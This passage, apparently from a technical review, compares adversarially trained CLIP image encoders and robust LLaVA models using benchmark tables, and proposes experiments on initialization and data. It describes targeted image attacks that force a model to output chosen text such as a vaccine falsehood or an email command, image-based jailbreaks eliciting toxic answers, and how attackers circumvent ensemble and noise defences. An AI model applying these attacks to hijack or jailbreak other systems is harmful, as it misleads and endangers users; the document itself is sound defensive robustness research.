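| LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8 | 31.3 | 22.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Most of the robustness comes from the encoder. Under attack at 8/255, replacing FARE⁴ with ΔCLIP raises the caption score by 46 points, and adversarial tuning at 8/255 adds another 5. The tuning also adds 11 points on questions. On clean images, however, it lowers question accuracy by 5 points and the caption score by 11.5. Under attack at 4/255, Δ²LLaVA⁸ is slightly worse than ΔLLaVA at captions and 1.4 points better at questions, which is within the margin of error for 500 questions. Δ²LLaVA⁴ is the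 better choice against small changes because it beats ΔLLaVA on both tasks under attack and loses little on clean images.

The plain LLaVA in this table uses 224-pixel images and ΔLLaVA uses 336-pixel images, which helps explain why ΔLLaVA is ahead on clean questions. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues compared ΔLLaVA with a LLaVA that uses OpenAI's CLIP-336 encoder. ΔLLaVA scored 75.9% on VQAv2, against 76.6% for the plain model, and 45.1% against 46.1% on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. These losses are small, but OpenAI's encoder is again the smaller and older one. No one has published a LLaVA with CLIPA-v2's encoder, which would be the matched baseline.

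Reading remains fragile under attack. At 8/255, TextVQA accuracy falls to 17.7% for ΔLLaVA and 22.5% for Δ²LLaVA⁸. LLaVA with FARE⁴ gets 4.2%.

### Making the model write a chosen text

Wang and colleagues used six texts for the targeted attacks, including a false claim about vaccines, advice to sell stocks and a command to an email program. They attacked ten COCO images per text with 5,000 steps of APGD, and people judged whether the model had written the text. The caption score in the table measures how well the model still described the attacked image.

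| Model | Attack success, 8/255 | Attack success, 16/255 | Caption score, 8/255 | Caption score, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP | 100% | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ | 0% | 26.7% | 54.5 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 1.7% | 65.0% | 57.9 | 8.0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 1.7% | 55.0% | 103.5 | 18.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 0% | 20.0% | 91.3 | 41.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 0% | 3.3% | 94.5 | 37.0 |

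At 4/255, the attack succeeded every time on the plain model and never on the others. At 16/255, a robust encoder alone did not reliably stop it. ΔLLaVA wrote the attacker's text in 33 of 60 attempts and LLaVA with FARE⁴ in 39, a difference that could be chance. With adversarial tuning at 8/255, the attack succeeded in only 2 of 60. A team worried about strong targeted attacks therefore has good reason to add the tuning, though it does little against small changes.

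A bad model can have a low attack success rate, because a model that ignores the image is hard to control through it. TeCoA⁴ has a lower success rate than ΔLLaVA at 16/255, but its captions score only half as well at 8/255. Wang and colleagues suspect that it resists attacks at the expense of usefulness. Even Δ²LLaVA⁸ describes images badly at 16/255, so an attacker who can't dictate its answers can still ruin them.

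The images altered to attack Δ²LLaVA also look different. At 16/255, some contain visible fragments of the target text, even though the attack only follows gradients. The most effective way to make a model with a robust encoder write certain words seems to be drawing those words in the image. Wang and colleagues suggest training on images with misleading writing as a further defence.

### An outside comparison of encoders

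The team that built ΔCLIP produced all of these results. Malik and colleagues, who work elsewhere, published a broader comparison in June 2026. It extends *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), in which AdvXL's ViT-g/14 scored 47.1 on COCO captioning under attack at 8/255 and FARE⁴ scored 18.0.

Training a LLaVA for every encoder takes a lot of compute, so both papers begin with a less demanding zero-shot test, in which a trained matrix converts an encoder's image vectors into CLIP's. They attack the images with PGD-10 at 1/255 to lower the similarity between each image and the correct text. AdvXL's ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 stayed robust, while in the 2025 version the networks trained adversarially on ImageNet alone had a robust accuracy below 60% on every dataset. Malik and colleagues conclude that the test predicts which encoders will work in LLaVA. The test ranked AdvXL above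 a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, and the later LLaVA results gave the same order. But they trained a LLaVA with only three of the robust encoders in the test, and the ViT-B/16 is by far the smallest of the three. The test is useful for ruling out poor encoders, but there is little evidence that it can choose between good ones.

For the main comparison, they trained LLaVA with eight encoders and attacked 500 images per dataset in two ways. The weaker attack runs APGD for 100 steps against one correct caption or answer, using half precision for speed. The stronger one, which they call APGD-Ensemble, attacks several correct captions or answers in turn. Using several captions matters because a model's output can move away from one reference caption and still match another. APGD-Ensemble also sets aside the images on which the model already fails and attacks the rest again in single precision.

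They retrained FARE⁴ with 336-pixel images, which removes one of ΔCLIP's advantages in the earlier comparison. The table gives the average caption score on COCO and Flickr30k. Sim-CLIP is another method for adversarially fine-tuning CLIP.

| Encoder | Clean | APGD, 8/255 | APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE⁴, ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
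| Sim-CLIP⁴, ViT-L/14 | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | 82.9 | 54.7 | 32.9 |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ViT-L/14 | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H, ViT-H/14 | 100.0 | 69.6 | 44.2 |

Adversarial pretraining keeps its advantage in this test. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture and size as FARE⁴, but its caption score under the stronger attack is more than three times as high. Its average accuracy on four sets of questions under that attack is 25.9%, compared with 14.2% for FARE⁴. ΔCLIP's larger size therefore can't be the main reason for its lead over FARE⁴ in LLaVA. AdvXLCLIP-L also improved robustness in OpenFlamingo, a multimodal model with a different language model.

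The absolute scores depend heavily on the attack. AdvXLCLIP-H's COCO score falls from 87.8 under single APGD to 57.2 under the ensemble, while FARE⁴'s falls from 48.6 to 17.9. AdvXLCLIP-H leads by about 39 points under both attacks, but testing with single APGD alone would have greatly overstated both models' robustness. Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues used a similar two-stage attack and measured 30.4 for FARE⁴ at 8/255, compared with 17.9 here.

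The Sim-CLIP⁴ row needs caution because its scores match those in the 2025 paper to the last digit, even though Malik and colleagues describe retraining the model at a new image size. FARE⁴ is the more reliable baseline.

### Which weights AdvXLCLIP refers to

Malik and colleagues describe the two AdvXLCLIP encoders as AdvXL models without the final ImageNet stage, and write that all their encoders are public. This is hard to reconcile with the AdvXL release. The weights table in Wang and colleagues' repository lists only a ViT-H/14 and a ViT-g/14, both after ImageNet training. AdvXL's ViT-L models use 16-pixel patches, while AdvXLCLIP-L uses 14-pixel patches. AdvXL's ViT-H/14 had also seen only 84-pixel images before the ImageNet stage, which would prepare it poorly for reading text in photographs. Yet AdvXLCLIP-H scores 42.3% on TextVQA, almost the same as OpenAI's CLIP at 42.9%.

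ΔCLIP fits these results better. ΔLLaVA's clean scores were 120.1 on COCO and 42.7% on TextVQA, close to the 122.7 and 42.3% of AdvXLCLIP-H. The address of the public ΔCLIP weights also contains "L/14", so a smaller version may exist. The AdvXLCLIP encoders may therefore be ΔCLIP models under another name, which would make the study an outside test of ΔCLIP. But Malik and colleagues cite the ΔCLIP paper separately, as concurrent work. Only they can confirm which weights they used, which anyone repeating their experiments would need to know.

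AdvXL's ViT-g/14, which finished its training on ImageNet labels, captions both clean and attacked images worse than the much smaller AdvXLCLIP-L. The difference is largest for reading. On clean TextVQA images, the ViT-g/14 gets 22.6% and AdvXLCLIP-L gets 39.0%. An ImageNet classifier rarely needs to read, so the last stage could well have removed this ability. If the AdvXLCLIP encoders are ΔCLIP models, however, they also trained with richer captions and larger images, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ImageNet stage. Either way, an encoder trained only on image-text pairs is the better choice for a multimodal model.

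### Adversarial tuning needs a robust encoder

Both teams found that adversarial instruction tuning fails with an ordinary CLIP encoder, so it cannot substitute for adversarial pretraining. Wang and colleagues report that the model crashed completely. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and clean accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the stronger attack, both measures were zero. The team kept the encoder frozen, so the attack could still change the image vectors almost arbitrarily, and the language model had no reliable image input to learn from.

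The same tuning also improved robustness with AdvXLCLIP-L. Under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, the caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. As in Wang and colleagues' results, the tuning helps more with questions than with captions, and its effect is small compared with that of the encoder.

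Malik and colleagues also found that tuning with three PGD steps gave slightly better results than one or five. LLaVA's training has an earlier stage that teaches the projection network to match the language model. Attacking the images in that stage too made practically no difference, so a team can limit the attacks to instruction tuning.

The two teams disagree about whether to train the encoder during this stage. Wang and colleagues trained it at a twentieth of the normal learning rate. Malik and colleagues found that training the encoder lowered the caption score under the stronger attack from 43.5 to 35.1, although clean scores rose slightly. They concluded that this training damages the robust features and that the encoder should stay frozen.

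The learning rate may explain the disagreement. Δ²LLaVA⁴ beat ΔLLaVA under attack on both tasks, so slow updates evidently don't have to destroy an encoder's robustness. But Wang and colleagues published no run with a frozen encoder, and their model might have done even better with one. Freezing is the safer default because a direct comparison supports it and it takes less memory.

### Other ways to fail

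Multimodal models sometimes mention objects that are not in the image. The POPE benchmark measures this by asking whether a certain object is present, and gives a score (F1) that is higher for more reliable answers. Adversarial pretraining again preserves more of the original model's ability than fine-tuning does:

| POPE score on clean images | Wang and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
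| OpenAI's CLIP | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| FARE⁴ | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| ΔCLIP / AdvXLCLIP-L | 84.8 | 83.4 |
| The same, with adversarial tuning | 83.0 to 84.2 | 84.8 |

Wang and colleagues thought FARE⁴'s lower resolution might explain some of its errors, such as overlooking traffic lights. But Malik and colleagues' 336-pixel FARE⁴ did no better, so the fine-tuning is the more likely cause. Adversarial tuning slightly lowered the score in one study and raised it in the other, so it probably has little effect on hallucination.

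Malik and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, using three texts, 25 images and 10,000 steps. At 8/255, these largely succeeded on FARE⁴ and failed on AdvXLCLIP-L. Wang and colleagues recorded only one success in 60 on FARE⁴ at 8/255, but they used half as many steps and different texts. A success rate near zero therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe against an attacker who runs more steps.

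A jailbreak attack alters the image so that the model complies with a harmful request. Given about 1,200 toxic prompts and an image altered by up to 16/255, LLaVA produced 573 toxic answers with OpenAI's CLIP, 274 with FARE⁴ and 217 with AdvXLCLIP-L. Adversarial tuning reduced the last figure to 196. The advantage over FARE⁴ is smaller here than for captions, perhaps because a toxic prompt can provoke a toxic answer on its own. Malik and colleagues give no count for unaltered images, so it isn't clear how many of the 196 answers the attack caused.

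Robust encoders handle low contrast and fog much worse than the original CLIP. Malik and colleagues applied fog, snow, blur and other ordinary damage to COCO images at five levels of severity. Between the mildest and the most severe loss of contrast, AdvXLCLIP-L's caption score fell by 95%, FARE⁴'s by 94% and the original CLIP's by 31%. For fog, the drops were 61%, 84% and 14%. This is possibly because training against small pixel changes makes the encoder insensitive to faint patterns, which are all that remains in a low-contrast image. AdvXLCLIP-L did about as well as CLIP with added noise, and better with JPEG compression. A team that plans to use a robust encoder outdoors, such as on a vehicle, should test it in bad weather first.

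Combining a robust encoder with an ordinary one doesn't help either. Some multimodal models use several encoders to capture more detail. When Malik and colleagues paired AdvXL's ViT-g/14 with CLIP, the COCO score under APGD at 8/255 fell from 75.6 to 10.9, because the attacker only has to mislead the weaker encoder.

Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to each image before processing it protects models with an ordinary encoder and takes little computation. The noise disrupts the attack's changes and barely affects clean images. It raised the cosine similarity between the vectors of the attacked and the clean image from 0.53 to 0.71. For AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial tuning, the similarity was about 0.95 without noise. The defence also raised caption scores to levels comparable with those of robust models, even when the attack averaged over many noisy copies. They recommend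 it only against attackers who don't know what happens to the image at inference, since a fully informed attacker could still get around it.

### Tests of Δ²LLaVA at larger budgets

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, tested Δ²LLaVA⁸ with much larger changes to the image. Two of them, Brian Bartoldson and Bhavya Kailkhura, also worked on ΔCLIP, so the test is not independent. The paper studies whether a model resists attacks better when it does more computation at inference, for instance by processing a longer prompt or reasoning before it answers. The group hypothesizes that this helps mainly when the model is already robust enough to follow instructions on attacked images.

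In one experiment, they asked the model for the shape, colour or texture of an object in four images and used PGD, with full knowledge of the model, to force a wrong answer. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed. For the last column, they also described the object correctly five times in the prompt and told the model to trust the text over the image.

| Model | 16/255 | 64/255 | 64/255, with the description |
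|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP | 5.7 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE² | 18.8 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | no success in 100 steps | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At 64/255, the attacker can change each colour value by up to a quarter of its range, which is plainly visible. The attack made Δ²LLaVA⁸ call a football a cube by turning the ball into something with corners. The plain model gave the same answer when the ball was covered in noise but kept its shape, so the robust model's error is closer to one a person might make.

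The result at 16/255 is weaker than it looks because it covers only twelve questions and a fixed step size, and Wang and colleagues had already broken the same model at this budget in 2 of 60 attempts, using 5,000 steps of APGD. McDonald and colleagues also chose FARE², the version of FARE trained at 2/255, which makes the contrast with fine-tuning larger than it would be with FARE⁴. On COCO captions at 4/255, their FARE² model scored 31.0, while FARE⁴ scored 52.8 in the ΔCLIP paper.

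Another test added an insulting sentence to a photograph as visible text and used PGD at 16/255 to make the model repeat it. An instruction to ignore text in the image made Δ²LLaVA⁸ much more resistant, raising the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. The instruction made little difference for FARE², and the attack still succeeded on the plain model. The instruction can therefore add to the protection a robust encoder provides but can't replace it.

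Attackers often lack access to a model's weights and have to make their images with other models. McDonald and colleagues tested this case with 200 such images, altered by up to 16/255, and 30 possible answers for each. Δ²LLaVA⁸ identified 62.0% of the objects both with and without the attack. FARE² fell from 61.5% to 56.0% and the plain model from 69.5% to 38.0%. When the models reasoned step by step first, accuracy on the attacked images rose to 73.0%, 65.5% and 44.5%, respectively. Against these attacks, FARE²'s brief fine-tuning at 2/255 gave most of the protection that Δ²LLaVA⁸ got from web-scale adversarial training.

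## Choosing between training from scratch and fine-tuning

ΔCLIP is far more robust than FARE⁴, but nobody has shown that random initialization is the reason. ΔCLIP was also trained on more than 2,000 times as many attacked images, with captions, and differs from FARE⁴ in almost every other setting. If the data explain the gain, a team might reach similar robustness by fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model for longer on better data.

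### Everything that differs

| | FARE⁴ | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Initial image encoder | OpenAI's CLIP | random weights |
| Images in adversarial training | 1.28 million ImageNet photographs | about 1.3 billion web images |
| Attacked samples, with repeats | 2.56 million | 5.76 billion |
| Text in training | none | web and synthetic captions, 1:1 |
| Loss | distance from the original CLIP vectors | contrastive loss and captioning loss |
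| Text encoder | OpenAI's | its own, trained on clean data |
| Size of image encoder | ViT-L/14, 304 million weights | ViT-H/14, 631 million weights |
| Image width in pixels | 224 | 112, then 224, then 336 |
| Attack budget | 4/255 | 4/255, then 8/255 |
| Attack steps | 10 | 2, then 3, then 4 |

Model size, image size and attack budget probably explain only about 5 points of a lead of more than 30. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied FARE to the even larger ViT-g/14, robust accuracy at 2/255 was 41.8%, about 6 points lower than for the ViT-L/14. They suspect the larger model did worse because its training batch was smaller. Whatever the cause, a bigger encoder does not make brief fine-tuning much more effective. The main candidates for explaining the rest of the lead are therefore the initial weights, the images, the number of samples, the text and the loss.

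Two of the differences, model size and image resolution, could be removed without any new training. Besides the ViT-H/14, Hugging Face hosts a second set of ΔCLIP weights, whose address suggests a ViT-L/14 for 224-pixel images. That would match FARE⁴ in both respects, so the two models could be attacked with the same images and settings. Wang and colleagues report zero-shot scores only for the ViT-H/14.

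### Evidence on initialization

No published experiment adversarially trains a CLIP-style model from two different sets of initial weights while keeping everything else the same. In the closest experiment, Malik and colleagues adversarially instruction-tuned LLaVA. The tuning failed with an ordinary CLIP encoder and worked with a robust one, but both encoders were already trained and kept frozen, so the tuning could not make the ordinary encoder robust. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what a long adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder itself would achieve.

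Starting from random weights is clearly not enough to guarantee better robustness than fine-tuning. In the LLaVA tests by Malik and colleagues, a ViT-B/16 trained adversarially from scratch on ImageNet did worse than FARE⁴ under the stronger attack, though it is also smaller and was never trained on captions. Singh and colleagues compared the two starting points directly for ImageNet classifiers and got better results from a clean pretrained network than from random weights. This may not hold for training on billions of samples, where the starting point's influence has more time to fade.

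Malik and colleagues argue that FARE's loss limits how robust an encoder can become, because the encoder has to match the original CLIP's vectors. This is plausible, since if some of those vectors depend on fine details that an attacker can change, an encoder can't both match them and ignore the details. They also tested AdPO, a fine-tuning method that trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs on clean images and reject outputs on attacked ones. It improved on FARE⁴ but remained similarly weak under the stronger attack. AdPO also fine-tunes on ImageNet, so the narrow data could equally be responsible for this weakness.

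### AdvFLYP: fine-tuning on web pairs

Xing and colleagues changed the data and the loss while still starting from CLIP. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes the image encoder of a ViT-B/32 on one million random pairs from LAION-400M, using the contrastive loss from CLIP's pretraining. PGD-2 attacks all 256 images of a batch together, with a budget and step size of 1/255. Training ran on a single A100 GPU and stopped after ten epochs without improvement in robustness on a small validation dataset.

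Web captions are noisy, and attacking an image with a bad caption can distort its vector. The full version of AdvFLYP therefore adds two penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + L_{\text{logit}} + L_{\text{feat}}$$

For an image $x$ and its attacked version $z$, the feature penalty is

$$L_{\text{feat}} = \|f(z) - f_0(z)\| + \|f(z) - f(x)\|$$

averaged over the batch, with all vectors scaled to length 1 and $f_0$ the original CLIP encoder. The logit penalty makes the same two comparisons between the probabilities that the model assigns to the captions. The feature penalty mainly protects clean accuracy, raising it from 54.3% to 57.5% when used alone. The logit penalty alone raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.9% to 37.4%.

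The table gives averages over 14 datasets other than ImageNet. PMG-AFT adds the logit penalty to TeCoA, and TGA-ZSR instead adds a loss on which parts of the image the model attends to. All the fine-tuned models used ViT-B/32.

| Accuracy, % | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.0 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
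| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 | 16.6 | 2.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3 | 33.9 | 17.0 | 2.3 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | 54.3 | 34.9 | 19.0 | 4.2 |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.8 | 37.7 | 20.4 | 4.0 |

AdvFLYP recovers 4.5 of the 10.7 points of clean accuracy that TeCoA loses, and its robust accuracy at 1/255 is 5.6 points higher. FARE keeps more clean accuracy but is much less robust here. Xing and colleagues also tested with PGD-10 and with CW-10, a ten-step attack that uses a different loss. TGA-ZSR scored about 38% under both but almost zero under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack results matter when choosing a fine-tuned model.

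Training on more pairs helps considerably. With 100,000 pairs, the full method reached 53.7% clean accuracy and 31.8% under AutoAttack at 1/255. With a million pairs, clean accuracy rose by 2.2 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.9. If clean accuracy kept rising by 2.2 points with each tenfold increase in pairs, matching the original CLIP would take roughly 700 million pairs, about half of DataComp-1B. Two measurements are far too few to support that extrapolation, but they give good reason to try 10 or 100 million pairs.

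The gain over TeCoA comes from several changes, and Xing and colleagues' other experiments help to separate them:

| Loss | Training data | Penalties | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA's | ImageNet, class labels | both | 33.9% |
| Contrastive | ImageNet, class labels | logit | 33.3% |
| Contrastive | ImageNet, generated captions | both | 36.9% |
| Contrastive | web pairs | both | 37.7% |

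Switching to the contrastive loss did not improve results while the text was still a class label. Adding captions brought most of the improvement, and moving to web pairs added less than a point on average. Web pairs were about 5 points better on cars and on scenes, but captioned ImageNet was 5 points better on pets. The web captions were also much noisier than the generated ones, so web images with good captions might do better than either dataset. ΔCLIP was trained on web images with good captions, but no one has published a fine-tuning run that uses such data.

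Narrow data alone also lower clean accuracy, but only modestly. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs, its average clean accuracy on the 14 datasets fell by 1.6 points. Fine-tuning on 100,000 unaltered web pairs raised it by 0.1 points. Most of TeCoA's much larger loss must therefore come from the attacks, or from combining them with narrow data.

### QT-AFT: guiding the attack with captions

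QT-AFT, short for Quality Text-guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning, is the caption-guided method of Waseda and colleagues. For an attacked ImageNet photograph $z_i$ with a generated caption of about 50 words, its loss is

$$L_{\text{QT-AFT}} = \|f(z_i) - f_0(x_i)\|_2^2 - \lambda \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the right caption and λ is 10. They trained for two epochs with PGD-10 at 4/255, almost the same recipe as for FARE⁴.

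On a ViT-B/16, accuracy averaged over 16 datasets was 51.6% on clean images and 25.8% under AutoAttack at 4/255. FARE averaged 50.3% and 22.4%, and TeCoA averaged 43.3% and 21.8%.

On the ViT-L/14, QT-AFT's average robust accuracy was slightly below FARE's because of a single dataset, PCAM. It contains microscope images of tissue in two classes, so always giving the same answer is right about half the time. FARE scores 48.0% on PCAM both with and without an attack, which suggests that it always gives the same answer. QT-AFT classifies 60.7% of the clean images correctly, but only 28.4% under attack. Without PCAM, QT-AFT has the higher average robust accuracy, at 24.3% compared with 23.5% for FARE.

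*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also uses descriptions to guide the attack. It reports that images altered to fool CLIP when simple text defines the classes may no longer fool it when richer text does. Training on attacks against richer text improved robustness across 16 datasets.

### How much of the gap these methods close

QT-AFT's ViT-L/14 allows a rough comparison with ΔCLIP because both trained and faced tests at 4/255. Eight datasets appear in both papers.

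| Average over eight datasets, % | FARE⁴ | QT-AFT | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.2 | 52.4 | 71.5 |
| Attacked at 4/255 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 53.3 |

The FARE⁴ figures here come from Waseda and colleagues. QT-AFT closes about 10% of the clean gap between FARE⁴ and ΔCLIP and about 2% of the robust gap. The papers used different test images and attacks, which could shift these scores by a few points but couldn't create a 33-point gap. Better captions on ImageNet photographs are not enough to match ΔCLIP.

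The same calculation can't be done for AdvFLYP. Its main scores are for attacks of 1/255, a quarter of the budget in ΔCLIP's tests, and its encoder cuts an image into 49 patches, compared with 576 for ΔCLIP's. Using AdvFLYP's 4.0% at 4/255 would be just as misleading, because the model wasn't trained against attacks that large. TeCoA's results show how much this matters. A ViT-B/32 trained with TeCoA at 1/255 scored 2.5% at 4/255, while a ViT-L/14 trained with it at 4/255 averaged 23.3% in Wang and colleagues' tests on nine datasets. A fair test of web fine-tuning would use a ViT-L/14 and a training budget of 4/255.

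### Why robustness may need more data

There is also a theoretical reason to expect large gains from data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, describe a task where one example is enough for ordinary accuracy but robustness takes many. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and $d$ numerical features:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

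Here θ is an unknown vector whose entries are typically about 1 in size, $g$ is standard Gaussian noise, and σ grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. The noise in any single feature is much larger than the signal, but $d$ features together make the label easy to predict. A learner with $n$ examples can average them to estimate θ:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i = \theta + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,g'$$

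where $g'$ is again standard noise. The learner then predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. With a suitable constant in σ, a single example gives at least 99% clean accuracy with high probability.

An attacker who may change every feature by ε can shift $w^\top x$ by ε times the sum of the absolute values of $w$. With few examples, most of $w$ is noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the shift is about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The true signal contributes only about $d$. The classifier is therefore robust once $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is well below 1, which requires

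$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \propto \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learning method needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples for robust accuracy. This number grows with the dimension $d$, even though one example is enough for clean accuracy. For an image with 150,528 colour values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. The theorem doesn't specify the constants and measures $\varepsilon$ relative to the signal, so we can't use it to calculate how many photographs a CLIP model needs.

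The theorem assumes Gaussian data, but photographs aren't Gaussian, and the result depends on the distribution. In a second task with binary features, Schmidt and colleagues found that rounding the inputs removes the need for extra data to make the classifier robust. Unlike CLIP, the classifier in the Gaussian task becomes robust when trained on enough clean examples, without any attacks. The theorem supports using more data in adversarial training, but it gives no reason to prefer random initialization.

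*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) showed that the additional examples don't need human labels. In the Gaussian task, a classifier trained on a few labelled examples can label many more, and a robust classifier can learn from those. With 500,000 additional images, this method exceeded the best earlier robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 5 points. It assumes that the first classifier is fairly accurate and that enough of the new images are relevant to the task.

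Web-scale training only partly meets these conditions. Captions replace the generated labels, but many are vague or wrong. DataComp-1B is broad enough to contain relevant images for most zero-shot tasks, though ΔCLIP's poor results on satellite images suggest that coverage is uneven. FARE is closer to Carmon and colleagues' method because the original CLIP supplies a target vector for every image. Running FARE on web images instead of ImageNet would be a simple test of whether it is limited by narrow data or by its loss.

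### Whether some clean accuracy must be lost

One reason for pessimism is that Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which robustness always reduces clean accuracy. They assume that the features an attacker can't reverse are too unreliable to give the same accuracy on their own as all the features together.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) questioned whether this describes real images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, they measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard datasets. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair differed by about 54/255 in some colour value, far more than twice the usual budget of 8/255. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images must therefore exist. They concluded that the observed trade-off comes from current training methods, including how well those methods generalize to new images.

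Training may not find a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even if one exists. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied regression tasks where the best predictor is both. Training on altered examples could still harm ordinary accuracy when data were limited. Adding unlabelled examples, with targets from a standard model, improved robustness without that loss. Their proof covers linear regression with noiseless labels, so it is only suggestive for CLIP.

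CLIP doesn't fully fit either side's assumptions. It has no fixed set of classes, and the same web photograph can appear with two different captions, so classes aren't always clearly separated. Fine distinctions, such as between two aircraft models, might also depend on details that an attacker can erase. ΔCLIP's estimated loss of 2 to 5 points on ImageNet could be unavoidable, or it could shrink with longer training. But the much larger losses of FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ aren't necessary for robustness, since ΔCLIP is more robust and loses less.

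### Three practical routes

Most teams should first try the released ΔCLIP weights. Hugging Face lists both *delta_clip_h14_336* and the smaller model under the CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification with attribution. The smaller model's page also gives code for loading it with OpenCLIP. The weights suit applications whose images resemble ordinary web photographs and whose attackers make small pixel changes. ΔCLIP's vectors don't match those of OpenAI's CLIP, so a search engine switching from CLIP would have to recompute its stored image vectors, and a LLaVA model would need retraining. FARE is easier to add to an existing system because its vectors stay close to CLIP's.

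Fine-tuning on web pairs makes sense when a team has to keep a particular encoder, needs a much smaller model or works with images that ΔCLIP handles badly. AdvFLYP is a good starting recipe, but the attack strength used in training should match the expected attack, and the team should use as many well-captioned pairs as it can. If the model will be used on satellite images, the pairs should include some. Public checkpoints can serve as baselines. On Hugging Face, the *QT-AFT* page has a ViT-B/16 and a ViT-L/14 under the MIT licence. The *AdvFLYP* page has two versions of the ViT-B/32 but lists no licence, so a company should ask before using them. A team could also adversarially fine-tune ΔCLIP on data from its own domain, using a low learning rate and checking regularly that the encoder stays robust.

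Training from scratch is worth considering when neither route reaches the required robustness, or when a team needs control over the architecture or training data. It requires a budget in the tens of thousands of dollars for a large model, and staff time to monitor the run. A team that only wants a robust ViT-L/14 or ViT-H/14 for ordinary photographs has little reason to repeat ΔCLIP's training.

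### The experiment that would decide

The missing experiment is to fine-tune a clean CLIP model adversarially with the same data and compute as a run from random initialization. A team could do this with two ViT-B/16 models:

1. Take a clean CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B and freeze its text encoder for both runs.
2. Start one image encoder from random weights and the other from the clean model's weights.
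3. Train both on the same attacked images and captions, with the same loss, schedule and number of samples. Choose the best learning rate for each in short trials, since a pretrained encoder usually needs a lower one.
4. Save checkpoints throughout and measure clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on datasets outside ImageNet.

If starting from clean CLIP weights works as well as or better than starting from random weights, random initialization has no benefit, and comparing checkpoints will show how much less training the clean start needs. If the random start wins after equally long training, the features of an ordinary CLIP model hinder adversarial training. A third run from the clean weights, with the same number of samples but only ImageNet photographs and generated captions, would measure the effect of web data separately.

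This comparison doesn't count the compute used to train the clean model, which is reasonable because good clean models are public. A team that has to train its own should add a fourth run, with adversarial training reduced by the compute used to train the clean image encoder. At the scale of AdvXL's smallest model, each run would cost roughly $600, so a team can cheaply resolve uncertainty about initialization before paying for another model like ΔCLIP.
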